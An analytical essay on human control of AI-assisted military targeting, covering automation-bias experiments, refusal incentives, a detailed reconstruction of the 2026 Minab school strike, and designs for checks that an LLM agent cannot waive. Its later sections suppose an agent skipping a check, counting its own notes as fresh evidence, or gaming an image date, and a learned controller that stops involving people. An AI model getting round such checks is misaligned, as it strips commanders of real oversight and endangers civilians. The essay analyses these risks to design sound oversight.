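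The last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which a participant could verify the answer from the picture. The cadets' advantage remained after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. This is encouraging evidence that military training helps, but the academy also selects its students, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection. The groups also took the survey three years apart.

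The 44.4 percent in the last row may overstate how often cadets rejected good advice, because the counts behind it look odd. The paper describes these trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and reports 516 of them for the cadets. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and an AI advised them in about 44 percent of all rounds, which would be roughly 520 of these. The AI would have had to contradict them almost every time it gave advice, which is implausible because its advice was right or wrong at random. The 44.4 percent may therefore include cadets who were right from the start and kept an answer that the AI agreed with. If so, cadets rejected good advice much less often. By the same reasoning, the 8.3 percent may understate how often wrong advice made a cadet give up a right answer.

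Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was not (4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, because the experimenters randomised that. An officer who has learned to rely on test results needs those results to be accurate, and the Air Force's "confidently wrong" targeting tool would probably have misled a well-trained officer more than a careless one.

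Both experiments probably understate the danger in a real approval. Participants chose an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approving officer often starts from the recommendation. The experiments therefore could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. The AI adviser offered only a friend-or-enemy identification, while a language model can write a fluent argument for its choice. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that making people verify the output independently is the best protection, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

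However, the participants were not professional analysts. Kahn and colleagues would like the experiment repeated with sergeants and mid-career officers, who might do better or worse than 22-year-old cadets.

Competence alone does not make a review useful. If an officer is right 77 percent of the time, like the cadets in practice, and the software is right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, then the software is right in 85 percent of the cases where they disagree. An officer with no other information would do best to defer to the software every time, so the approval would add nothing. The review is worth having only if the officer has information that the software lacks or can recognise the kinds of case in which it fails.

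### Whether an officer can afford to refuse

A command can compare how long it takes to approve a target with how long it takes to refuse one. If approval takes a click and refusal takes a written explanation and a call to a colonel, an officer with 86 seconds for each target will not refuse often, even though refusal is allowed. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove much of the difference and leave a record of the officer's thinking.

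Wrongful refusals are easier to discover than wrongful approvals. If an officer refuses a strike on a real launcher and it later fires, everyone will know who refused, but if an officer approves a strike on a lorry carrying pipes, the damage report may simply record a destroyed truck. When the software is good, as in the example where 99 of 108 refusals were of real targets, officers who refuse will usually look wrong. A commander who judges officers by visible mistakes would then penalise caution without meaning to. The remedy is to investigate approvals as thoroughly as refusals, using random samples of both.

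Officers also face pressure to refuse. Kahn and colleagues report that psychologists have found that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, which ought to make refusal the safer choice. That may not hold in a command that counts targets struck per day, or in one whose own troops are under fire.

The measures for this test are the weakest of the five. If a personnel file records no punishments for refusal, the command may be tolerant, or everybody in it may have learned not to refuse. Promotions and postings take years to show a pattern. Anonymous surveys are quicker, and a command could use them to ask its officers what they think would happen to them if they refused three times in one night.

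Standing procedures can also push officers to accept a system's recommendations. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot missile system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe an error in an automated identification aid, which an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made worse. Kahn and colleagues add that if a military's procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. More training against automation bias would not help much in that case, because the operators would be following instructions.

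### Whether a refusal changes anything

To test the last condition, a command can check whether each refused target is struck within the next several days, under another officer's approval or a broader one. If many are, the refusals are having little effect. Some of those strikes may be justified. An officer might refuse because the latest image is a week old, and a new image an hour later might settle the question. Auditors therefore need to check whether anything changed between the refusal and the strike, or whether the staff simply found someone who would approve it.

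With ten approval seats, staff can more easily resubmit a refused file to a different officer. Suppose each officer wrongly approves 10 percent of false targets. If a false target goes to five officers in turn, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The extra seats give each officer more time, but resubmission has roughly quadrupled the chance of a wrong approval. A rule that keeps each refusal and its reason attached to the file, and requires the next officer to address that reason, prevents this.

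A refusal should also lead to a correction in the database. If an officer rejects the warehouse because a food company now uses it, and nobody corrects the record, the software may propose it again the next day to someone who doesn't know about the company. Years before the Minab strike, analysts reportedly warned that Iranian target records were out of date but did not get them corrected.

The timing of a refusal also matters. If a strike goes ahead unless someone objects, a command can test whether objections come in time by having officers object at random moments in exercises and counting how many simulated strikes stop.

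### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions. They were concerned that AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

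This appears to be the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The commission also put the +972 article on Lavender into the record. None of the listed witnesses represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was not a debate between the two sides.

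*As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a Senate hearing at the end of April that the US "absolutely" had to stay ahead in AI, and named targeting cycles among the things AI improves. The Pentagon's promise that commanders remain in charge of every decision addresses whether a person approves, but the witnesses object that a person can approve without having much control. The Pentagon could answer that objection better with figures on review times, refusals and planted errors, which it could probably publish in summary without revealing any target.

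The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would bar intentionally lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). By itself, that wording would allow an officer to approve everything unread, because the officer would still be in the loop.

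Another provision goes further and would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is close to the test of independent evidence, and it would rule out a reviewer who reads only the software's summary. Its effect would depend on what counts as a source other than AI. A drone photograph might qualify even if software had picked it out of 10,000 others and drawn a box around the target. A human analyst's report might also qualify, even if the target had changed a lot since it was written.

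## The Minab school strike, traced decision by decision

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. AP (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN, July), though other counts are lower. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and the American target database still listed it as a military site.

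Analysts tracking a moving truck have only minutes to notice a mistake, but the school stood in the same place for about ten years, and several people had a chance to correct its file. The evidence about what those people did is patchy. The Pentagon has published no findings, so much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials, and some comes from news sites repeating other outlets' reports.

### Ten years in which the file could have changed

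The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which were a lawful target. Just Security, a site on national security law, says the school building was originally part of that base and was separated from it between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found from satellite images that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022 further walls cut off another building, now a medical clinic.

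An American analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which retells a Los Angeles Times report, reports that the analyst had used a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

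That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. US forces had the same problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some of their target data was 10 or 20 years old.

It is odd that several reviews all missed the school. Nobody has said how many there were, but four independent reviews, each with an even chance of catching the change, would all miss it only about 6 percent of the time. They would be much more likely to all miss it if every reviewer opened the same file, with the same label and the same old picture. A reviewer may also have noticed the change but lacked the access to edit the record.

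The Decoder, citing the New York Times, says the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had had its own entrances for three years and a play area for at least two. If these dates are right, the imagery's age cannot fully explain the mistake, because even imagery that old should have shown signs of a school. Perhaps nobody looked at it closely, or the people who looked were confirming the building's position and had no reason to ask what it was for.

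The wrong description then reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets, supplied "target coding" that labelled the school a military target in the file Central Command received.

Lowell, in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, adds that once a building is on file as a target, it may go unreviewed until a strike is under consideration. This saves analysts time in peacetime, but it means thousands of old files need checking at once in the weeks before a war.

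### The warnings

CNN reported on 7 July that the military's own systems had warned about the outdated intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), retelling the CNN story, describes repeated warnings to re-verify it. Analysts could not update everything in time, although a separate tool had detected the changes at the school. Officials were told that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

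Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" while rushing to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the mistake.

If that is accurate, these commanders had a reason for doubt and went ahead, unlike an officer who approves a file with no visible fault. However, the published accounts describe warnings about potential targets in Iran generally, and do not establish that any commander saw a warning about this building. A warning that applies to hundreds of files is easy to disregard because it doesn't identify which one is for a school.

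Suppose that heeding the warnings meant rechecking 1,000 targets at two hours each. That is 2,000 hours of work, or ten eight-hour days for 25 analysts. These numbers are invented, and a complicated site could take much longer. But the United States chose when to start the war, and buildings, unlike launchers, don't move. Commanders could have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list and struck them a week later. Waiting could lose the advantage of surprise, because the people and equipment inside a base may disperse once the bombing starts. Somebody should have weighed that serious military concern against the risk that the file was wrong. The word "expediency" suggests that nobody weighed it carefully.

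The Pentagon had also cut staff who do this kind of checking. Michigan Public (2026) reports a 90 percent cut to teams that help make sure targets are military sites. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased report on the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians. The centre lost most of its employees, gave up a database of records, and was building an AI assistant to speed up its work. Neither account shows that the staff who were cut would have looked at this school.

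### Vetting, and the last look before launch

Vetting, in which intelligence agencies check what a target is, was optional. It is not publicly known whether anyone requested it for the school. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but that may have been a different, lighter check. A former senior intelligence official quoted in The Decoder's account considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

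Vetting might not have saved the school. The DIA had supplied the wrong label, and if the agencies had answered from the same records, they would have confirmed the error. Vetting could have caught it only if an analyst had looked at a recent image, or at the 2019 note, without starting from the label.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor, cites former military leaders who said the naval complex would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list compiled over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. Human reviewers should have had one more chance to catch an error 24 to 48 hours before the strike, when they would have checked the targets again and sent anything odd for closer analysis by computer vision. Under that procedure, the software examines a building only after a person flags it, so it can't catch a problem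 the reviewer misses.

These former leaders were describing normal practice, and they may not know what happened in February. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, asked whether a person had verified the target at all. No official appears to have answered publicly.

### The twelve decisions

The table lists the decisions in the targeting cycle, with the correction of the database added at the top. "Bad information" means whoever made the decision relied on the wrong description of the building. The last column is an interpretation of the press accounts.

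| Decision | What is publicly known | Status at Minab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting the database | An analyst flagged changes in 2019, and several reviews followed | Existed, but nobody made the correction |
| 1. Commander's guidance | Commanders were in a rush for targets | Exercised, apparently in favour of speed |
| 2. Nomination | The building was on file as a naval facility | Exercised on bad information |
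| 3. Vetting | Nobody has said whether Central Command asked for it | Optional, not known whether used |
| 4. Validation | No account describes the board or its reasoning | Required by doctrine; if exercised, on bad information |
| 5. Weapon choice | A Tomahawk cruise missile | Exercised on bad information |
| 6. Collateral damage estimate | No published estimate | Not known; if exercised, on bad information |
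| 7. Approval of the list | Senior commanders approved strikes despite the warnings | Exercised on bad information, with the warnings bypassed |
| 8. Detection | The building was already on file | Not needed |
| 9. Positive identification | Former officials would expect a human check in the last 48 hours | Not known; if exercised, it failed |
| 10. Choice of option | No published account | Not known; if exercised, on bad information |
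| 11. Strike order | A force launched the missile | Exercised on bad information |
| 12. Assessment | Two of three stages finished within a week | Third stage not ordered by early July |

At least four of these decisions (nomination, weapon choice, list approval and the strike order) relied on the same description of the building, and probably several more did too. Together they offered little more protection than a single decision would have, because one false entry was enough to make them all fail.

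Analysts estimating collateral damage have no reason to count 170 pupils in a building that the file lists as a naval facility. The classrooms would probably have been empty at night, but only someone who knew about the school had a reason to strike then.

The 2015 instruction on these estimates set a 90-day limit for imagery, and seven years is about 28 times that. The current limit may differ, but seven-year-old imagery would exceed any plausible one.

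The age of the intelligence also matters legally because commanders reportedly had access to warnings that the files were old, which makes it harder to argue that further checking was not feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes from the use of outdated intelligence that US forces failed to take all feasible precautions. Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question that depends partly on what individual commanders knew about this building.

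Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth offered a different justification in March, alleging that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Even if some schools were used that way, this would not explain the strike on Minab, because the file described the building as a naval facility, not as a school that had become a launch site.

### An assessment that stopped after two stages

Analysts completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, and their results indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage is a fuller review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, which the DIA almost always carries out after a noteworthy strike. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered it by early July.

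Reuters (2026) reported in March that Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, had ordered an administrative investigation led by an officer from outside the command. Such investigations usually include sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action.

A US official told CNN that this investigation was meant to replace the third-stage review. The official argued that the two could not run together because the investigators had to be independent of any agency involved in the strike. That argument has some merit, since the DIA would have been examining a mistake it helped to make. But one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead, and the two serve different purposes. An investigation into fault can take months without much harm to anyone except the families waiting for an answer, while commanders still choosing targets from the same database need to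 know within days what went wrong.

They apparently did not find out. Central Command "locked down" what the investigators learned from interviews, and only a handful of officers could see it. The strikes meanwhile continued. If even one file in 1,000 had a similar fault, the 13,000 targets of the first 38 days would have included about 13 of them. (The rate is invented, and nobody has published a real one.)

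CNN's sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Hegseth and the White House were angry, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat. If they are right, people at the end of the kill chain had lost the freedom to report bad news, much as an approving officer may lose the freedom to refuse a strike.

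The New York Times (2026) found that the naval base was hit again within around two hours of the first strikes. Even a first-stage damage report delivered on time might have come too late for whoever ordered the second attack to learn that rescuers were next door.

The public has waited much longer. President Trump at first blamed Iran, based on an early intelligence assessment that officials dismissed almost immediately, according to Lowell. He also claimed that Iran had Tomahawks, but munitions experts told Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore that it did not (*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). The outside officer submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

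In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An official said the delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Trump conceded that old intelligence or a mistake might have caused the strike, but doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report. In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The Pentagon appears not to have officially released it by early December.

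Without one, there is no official American count of the dead to set against the others:

| Source | Reported deaths |
| --- | --- |
| AP, July | Over 100 children |
| The Decoder | An estimated 120 children |
| Semafor | More than 150 people |
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 civilians, many of them children |
| Klare, May | Over 170 people, mostly students |
| Human Rights Watch, March | At least 175 people, according to Iranian authorities |
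| Bloomberg Government, May | About 180 people |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people |

The highest totals are close together, but they may all come from Iranian officials, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. The counts of children differ more, from just over 100 to 168.

### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a human mistake common in wartime. Semafor's sources also blamed people. The dates support them about the building's label in the database. The building had changed use by about 2016, and Maven had no language model until late 2024, so Claude cannot be why the database was wrong for most of that time.

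It is less clear what the software did with the wrong label. According to The Decoder, Claude, running in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CBS News could not verify whether the military used Claude in the school strike. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but also writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised. That seems to conflict with the former leaders cited by Semafor, who would expect the base to be on a list that people had built over decades. Both accounts could be true if Maven assembled its list from the older one.

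If planners chose the base themselves and Maven only displayed it, AI had almost nothing to do with the strike. If Maven ranked thousands of old files and put this one near the top, people made the factual error and the software helped make the base a priority for the first morning of the war. A third possibility is that the software dropped the warnings when it summarised the files. No published account reports that, and CNN's story that commanders bypassed the warnings suggests otherwise, since they could hardly have bypassed warnings they never received.

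In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) argues that the focus on AI draws too much blame away from the Pentagon. She groups Minab with two earlier American strikes. One hit a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other hit misidentified people in August 2021 and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The government called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". Crootof considers the Minab strike a preventable institutional failure too, although she accepts that AI can magnify old errors.

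Her argument is strong on remedies, because removing every language model from Maven would not change the school's listing in MIDB as a naval building. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, also pointed to the institution. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

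Woodcock and Dorsey agree that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. They claim that it carried the intelligence into operational decisions at unprecedented speed and scale, and left fewer opportunities for the verification that the law requires. According to CSIS, Maven allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day as before. Whether that extra capacity led to this strike depends on where the base ranked on the target list, which nobody outside the military knows. If commanders could otherwise have struck only the 100 most important targets, for example, they would have hit a base ranked 60th without Maven, but not one ranked 600th.

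The effect on verification doesn't depend on the ranking. If 25 analysts have one eight-hour day to check a list, they can spend two hours on each target when there are 100, and 12 minutes when there are 1,000. Unless the command adds analysts or gives them better tools, a tenfold increase in strikes cuts the checking time per target to a tenth, even for files that no AI has touched. This is the most convincing version of the case against AI at Minab. It also concerns how commanders used the capacity, because nothing in Maven forced them to use all of it on the first day.

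In November, former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI-supported systems in the war had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, said in the same article that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Software built for that purpose can work as programmed and still help send a missile into a school if nobody has designed it to check how old a file is.

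The public evidence best supports the neglected database and the bypassed warnings as causes. Speed and scale plausibly made these failures more dangerous, but the accounts lack the detail to show how much. Nothing published so far supports the idea that a model misidentified the school as a naval base.

### Where a different decision would have spared the school

The earliest opportunity to prevent the strike was also the easiest. If the analyst's 2019 note had reached the target database and somebody had acted on it, the school would have come off the list seven years before the war, and the speed of work and choice of software in February 2026 would not have mattered. That required either a link between two computer systems or one person with permission to edit the record.

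The warnings about outdated files were a second chance to catch the error, but commanders could bypass them. If the system had instead blocked each outdated file until a named person had checked a recent image, someone would have had to open a picture of this site. The play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017, so the review might have taken minutes. A tired reviewer with hundreds of files could still have missed the playground, but would at least have been asking whether the building was still a naval facility.

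Some targeting experts want software to compare target files with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. This check would probably have flagged the school, but the command already had warnings and went ahead, so another alert alone might have changed nothing. An extra alert helps only if someone has to resolve it before the strike.

More time would have helped the approving commander only if the commander had used it to check information outside the file. With only the wrong label and an unexamined picture to go on, the commander would probably have approved the strike even after two hours instead of two minutes. A second signatory would also have had to look beyond the file to make a difference.

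Generalising from Minab requires caution. It was a planned strike on a fixed building, so it reveals very little about what happens when an agent fuses sensor reports on a moving target. It also came to light because the victims were schoolchildren and there was video of the missile. If an equally old file had led to a Tomahawk strike on an empty warehouse, the damage report would probably have recorded a destroyed naval facility, and nobody would have looked further. The number of such strikes is unknown, and so is the number that people working without Maven would have made from the same database.

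Central Command may be able to answer the most important open question fairly easily by establishing who last opened the file on this building, when, and which image and warnings were on the screen. If a log of that exists, the officer who reported in April has presumably read it.

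## Where to place human decisions in an automated chain

At Minab, the warnings about old files came at a useful point, after the analysis and before the approval, but commanders could go ahead without answering them. Anyone redesigning a kill chain has to decide where a person looks at the target and what happens if that person objects or runs out of time. The table compares four placements. Its entries are judgments, since nobody appears to have published a trial comparing all four. Most militaries would combine several.

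| Placement | What it protects | Cost in time and people | Targets it suits | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria set before the operation | Speed, and calm debate about types of target | Days of senior staff time beforehand, almost none per target | Incoming missiles and shells | The criteria are too broad or wrong, or the situation changes |
| Check in the middle, on identity and age of evidence | The facts that later decisions rely on | Perhaps 40 analyst-minutes for a building, a minute or two for a vehicle | Fixed buildings, and launchers if the check is short | Bad files trip no trigger, or commanders override it routinely |
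| Approval at the end | A last chance to stop, and a named person who is responsible | Minutes per target from a scarce senior officer | Anything that can wait for an order | The officer sees only what earlier steps passed on |
| Review that varies with risk | Analysts' time, for the cases that need it most | Little for most targets, a lot for a few | Long mixed lists, and launchers in changing conditions | The measure of risk is wrong, so bad cases get the least review |

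An incoming shell leaves people very little time to decide whether to fire, so the defence relies mostly on criteria set beforehand. The US Army's C-RAM system fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at incoming rockets and mortar shells. An operator normally certifies the target, but the system can also run without one. DiNapoli argues that people control the system even then, because engineers studied the data and wrote their judgment of what counts as a threat into the software. This argument is persuasive for mortar shells, because few civilian objects fly like them.

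It is less persuasive on the ground. In one of DiNapoli's examples, a commander sends a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat at a specified location. If several men there fit the description, or the real target isn't wearing a hat, the drone can apply the criteria correctly and still kill a civilian. DiNapoli would hold the commander and the intelligence staff mainly responsible. That seems fair, but only a person looking at the man before the strike could have prevented his death.

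DiNapoli also argues that people can control a system as designers and testers, operators, or supervisors, and that less involvement in one role requires more in another. This is sensible up to a point, but testers who measure in spring how often the software mistakes lorries for launchers can't predict from those tests that a food company will move into the warehouse in May.

### A check that the agent cannot waive

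An agent that plans its own steps can decide that a check is unnecessary, sometimes for good reasons. Davidovic therefore recommends that some parts of the layer directing its steps "not get interpreted by LLMs". She doesn't give a design, but the failures at Minab suggest one.

It starts with fixed triggers. A short program in ordinary code compares each target file with limits that people have set, and holds the file if any of these is true:

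- Nobody has examined an image of the target taken in the last 90 days.
- A school, clinic or other protected site is within a set distance, according to the no-strike list or a public map.
- A sensor lost the target after someone last identified it.
- Two sensors disagree about what the object is.
- An analyst has recorded a doubt that nobody has answered.

The idea of a public map comes from targeting experts cited by The Decoder. The last trigger responds to a gap that lawmakers raised in a July letter to the Pentagon, published by the U.S. Senate (2026). They asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what formal review follows.

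The agent must not be able to write the values that the code reads. If the agent reports the age of the evidence, it may count its own note from this morning as fresh evidence, so the code should take the date from the camera's record instead. An agent told to work quickly could still reset that date by sending a drone past the building when cloud hides everything. The date should therefore reset only when a person confirms that the new picture shows the target clearly. The code also needs the reports as the sensors sent them, because if the agent merges two reports first, the disagreement trigger has nothing to compare.

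Every route to a strike also has to pass through the hold. The software that drafts strike orders should reject any held file, and the agent's account should not have permission to change the limits.

When the code holds a file, the file goes to an analyst who sees the raw evidence. For a building, that means the latest image beside an older one, without the database label. In the Minab case, according to Semafor, reviewers who didn't compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The analyst should write down what the building appears to be before seeing the label. An analyst who sees the label first is likely to ask whether the image is consistent with a naval facility, and a plain two-storey building usually is.

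A commander must be able to override the hold, because a launcher may be about to fire when the only clear picture is old. The commander should have to enter their name and a reason specific to that target. Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) pointed out in another July letter that the "expediency" reported at Minab came after weeks of planning for the war. A commander could still enter "expediency" as the reason, but would have to do so next to an image of the target, which might show a playground, and an investigator could later identify who entered it.

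Fixed triggers are seriously limited because they work only on what code can measure, such as dates, distances and gaps in a track. Food vans parked outside the warehouse would not cause any trigger on the list to hold the file unless an analyst noticed them and recorded a doubt.

### An invented example: 150 old files

The numbers in this example are invented. A command has 1,000 targets on its list, and 150 of them trip the old-data trigger. An analyst needs 40 minutes to check each file. Checking the 150 would take 100 analyst-hours, or five hours each for 20 analysts. Checking all 1,000 would take the same analysts about 667 hours in total, or 33 hours each, spread over several shifts.

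To estimate the benefit of the extra time, suppose 30 of the 1,000 files describe the wrong thing, 24 of those 30 are old files, and an analyst who checks a wrong file notices the error 90% of the time.

| | Check the 150 old files | Check all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst-hours | 100 | 667 |
| Time for 20 analysts | 5 hours | 33 hours |
| Wrong files found | About 22 | 27 |
| Wrong files left | About 8 | 3 |

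Finding each wrong file takes under five analyst-hours among the old files and about 105 among the other 850. A command short of analysts would do well to start with the old files. Because a mistake can kill a classroom of children, a command with a month before the war should probably check every file.

The result depends heavily on how well age predicts error. If the 30 wrong files were spread evenly through the list, only four or five of them would be old, and the trigger would be no better than picking 150 files at random. The command can test this by also checking some files that no trigger flagged, but 50 such checks take 33 analyst-hours, and even if all 50 files are correct, the error rate among the other unflagged files could still be nearly 6 percent.

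The extra work is modest at the pace of a real campaign. If 15 percent of the roughly 340 targets a day in Iran had triggered a check, analysts would have had 51 files to review each day. That is 34 hours of work, enough to occupy five people on eight-hour shifts.

If a commander can override the hold on all 150 files with one click, doing so will always be faster than checking them. If each release takes two minutes, because the commander has to open the file and give a reason, releasing all 150 takes five hours, in which time 20 analysts could have checked every file. The commander could still paste the same reason into every box, so somebody has to read the reasons and count the overrides. If commanders release 140 of 150 held files unchecked, the hold has little effect.

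### Letting the amount of review vary

A fixed trigger treats a building beside a market the same as one in a desert if their pictures are equally old. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, proposes a more flexible approach. The paper was written at the US Army War College in 2022 or later and is available through West Point. It describes a controller, which is ordinary software that determines how many steps a person must verify for each target, based on the AI's confidence in its detection and the risk tolerance the commander sets on a dial.

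Confidence and tolerance can each be low, moderate or high, which gives nine rules. When both are low, a person verifies the output of every step. When both are high, software does everything up to the final authorisation, which a person always gives. At the moderate level, a person intervenes if the AI's confidence or its assessment of the risk from the strike fails to meet a strict threshold.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, so that a one-point change in confidence doesn't suddenly remove a check. In the paper's example, a tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller counts minimum involvement as 0, moderate as 0.5 and maximum as 1. If two of the four rules call for moderate involvement,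 one for minimum and one for maximum, the result is

0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1) = 0.5

which means moderate. A result below 0.25 would mean minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 maximum.

There are good reasons to vary the amount of human review with the circumstances. Air Force Times reported that Maven's accuracy dropped sharply in bad weather, so a detection in fog should get closer review than one in sunshine. Lowrance and colleagues write that a commander whose troops are about to be overrun in open country can reasonably accept more risk than one firing into a city.

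This controller's weak point is its reliance on the AI's confidence. Under a risk-tolerant commander, it would have assigned the lightest review to the Air Force's experimental targeting tool, which was usually wrong but highly confident. The officer at the end of the chain would then have been the only person to look at the target, and would have seen a file full of confident findings. Confidence in a detection also does not show whether a database entry is out of date.

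The design allows more inputs, so an engineer could add the age of the data. But the controller blends its inputs, so the engineer would have to make sure that high confidence never outweighs the age of a seven-year-old picture. It would be safer to apply the fixed triggers first and let the controller add checks. A commander could then use the dial to increase review but couldn't use it to bypass the triggers.

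Lowrance and colleagues also suggest that a later version could learn when to involve people, through rewards and penalties based on whether a human had to correct its past decisions. This could go badly wrong if hurried officers correct almost nothing, because the software would then learn to almost never involve them.

### Strengthening human control, or relying on it less

Other proposals are meant to make the people in the chain more effective. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark wrote with 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to decide on a suitable action in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used.

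The toolkit recommends that militaries set limits on a system before anyone builds it, and agree in advance on the levels of risk at which a person must intervene. Intervention can mean overriding the system, switching it off, slowing the tempo (which the toolkit calls "tactical patience"), or having several operators review a target. The toolkit also recommends a recorder like the black box in an airliner. Because it covers many kinds of system, it doesn't set numerical thresholds, so a command would still have to decide whether "old" means 90 days or a year. The toolkit says AI agents will probably require changes to some of its practices.

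Bode (2026), who led the project, presented some of this work to a UN meeting in Geneva in June. *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* describes "nominal" human control, in which people seem to perform important legal and safety functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. Its remedies include letting users compare the AI's output with other intelligence and challenge it, and giving them channels to pass concerns up the chain of command. Bode acknowledges that these depend on the organisation being open to feedback. In 2019, an analyst recorded a concern about Minab, but it reached nobody who could act on it.

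Davidovic agrees that nominal control is a problem, but because she argues that agents displace human judgment when they fuse data, she advises governments to stop centring their safety strategy on human judgment wherever it can't be effective. A final sign-off in such places is "little more than window-dressing", she writes, and insisting on it distracts from measures that might work. She rejects a ban on language-model agents in data fusion and battle management as unrealistic because militaries and industries are already adopting them.

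Those measures include new testing methods, with red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults), trials in real conditions, and trials of people and software working together. She also wants guardrails that no language model interprets. Where human judgment remains part of the solution, she would limit how far removed it can be from the outcome, and would base that limit on why people want human judgment there.

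The value of holding the 150 old files for a person to check depends on the aim. If the aim is safety, the hold is useful for the whole list, because it sends the most doubtful files to someone who can catch the errors. If the aim is for a person to be able to explain why each building was a target, the hold does nothing for the other 850 files. Davidovic's advice and a check in the middle are therefore compatible, as long as nobody describes the 850 as targets that a person has examined.

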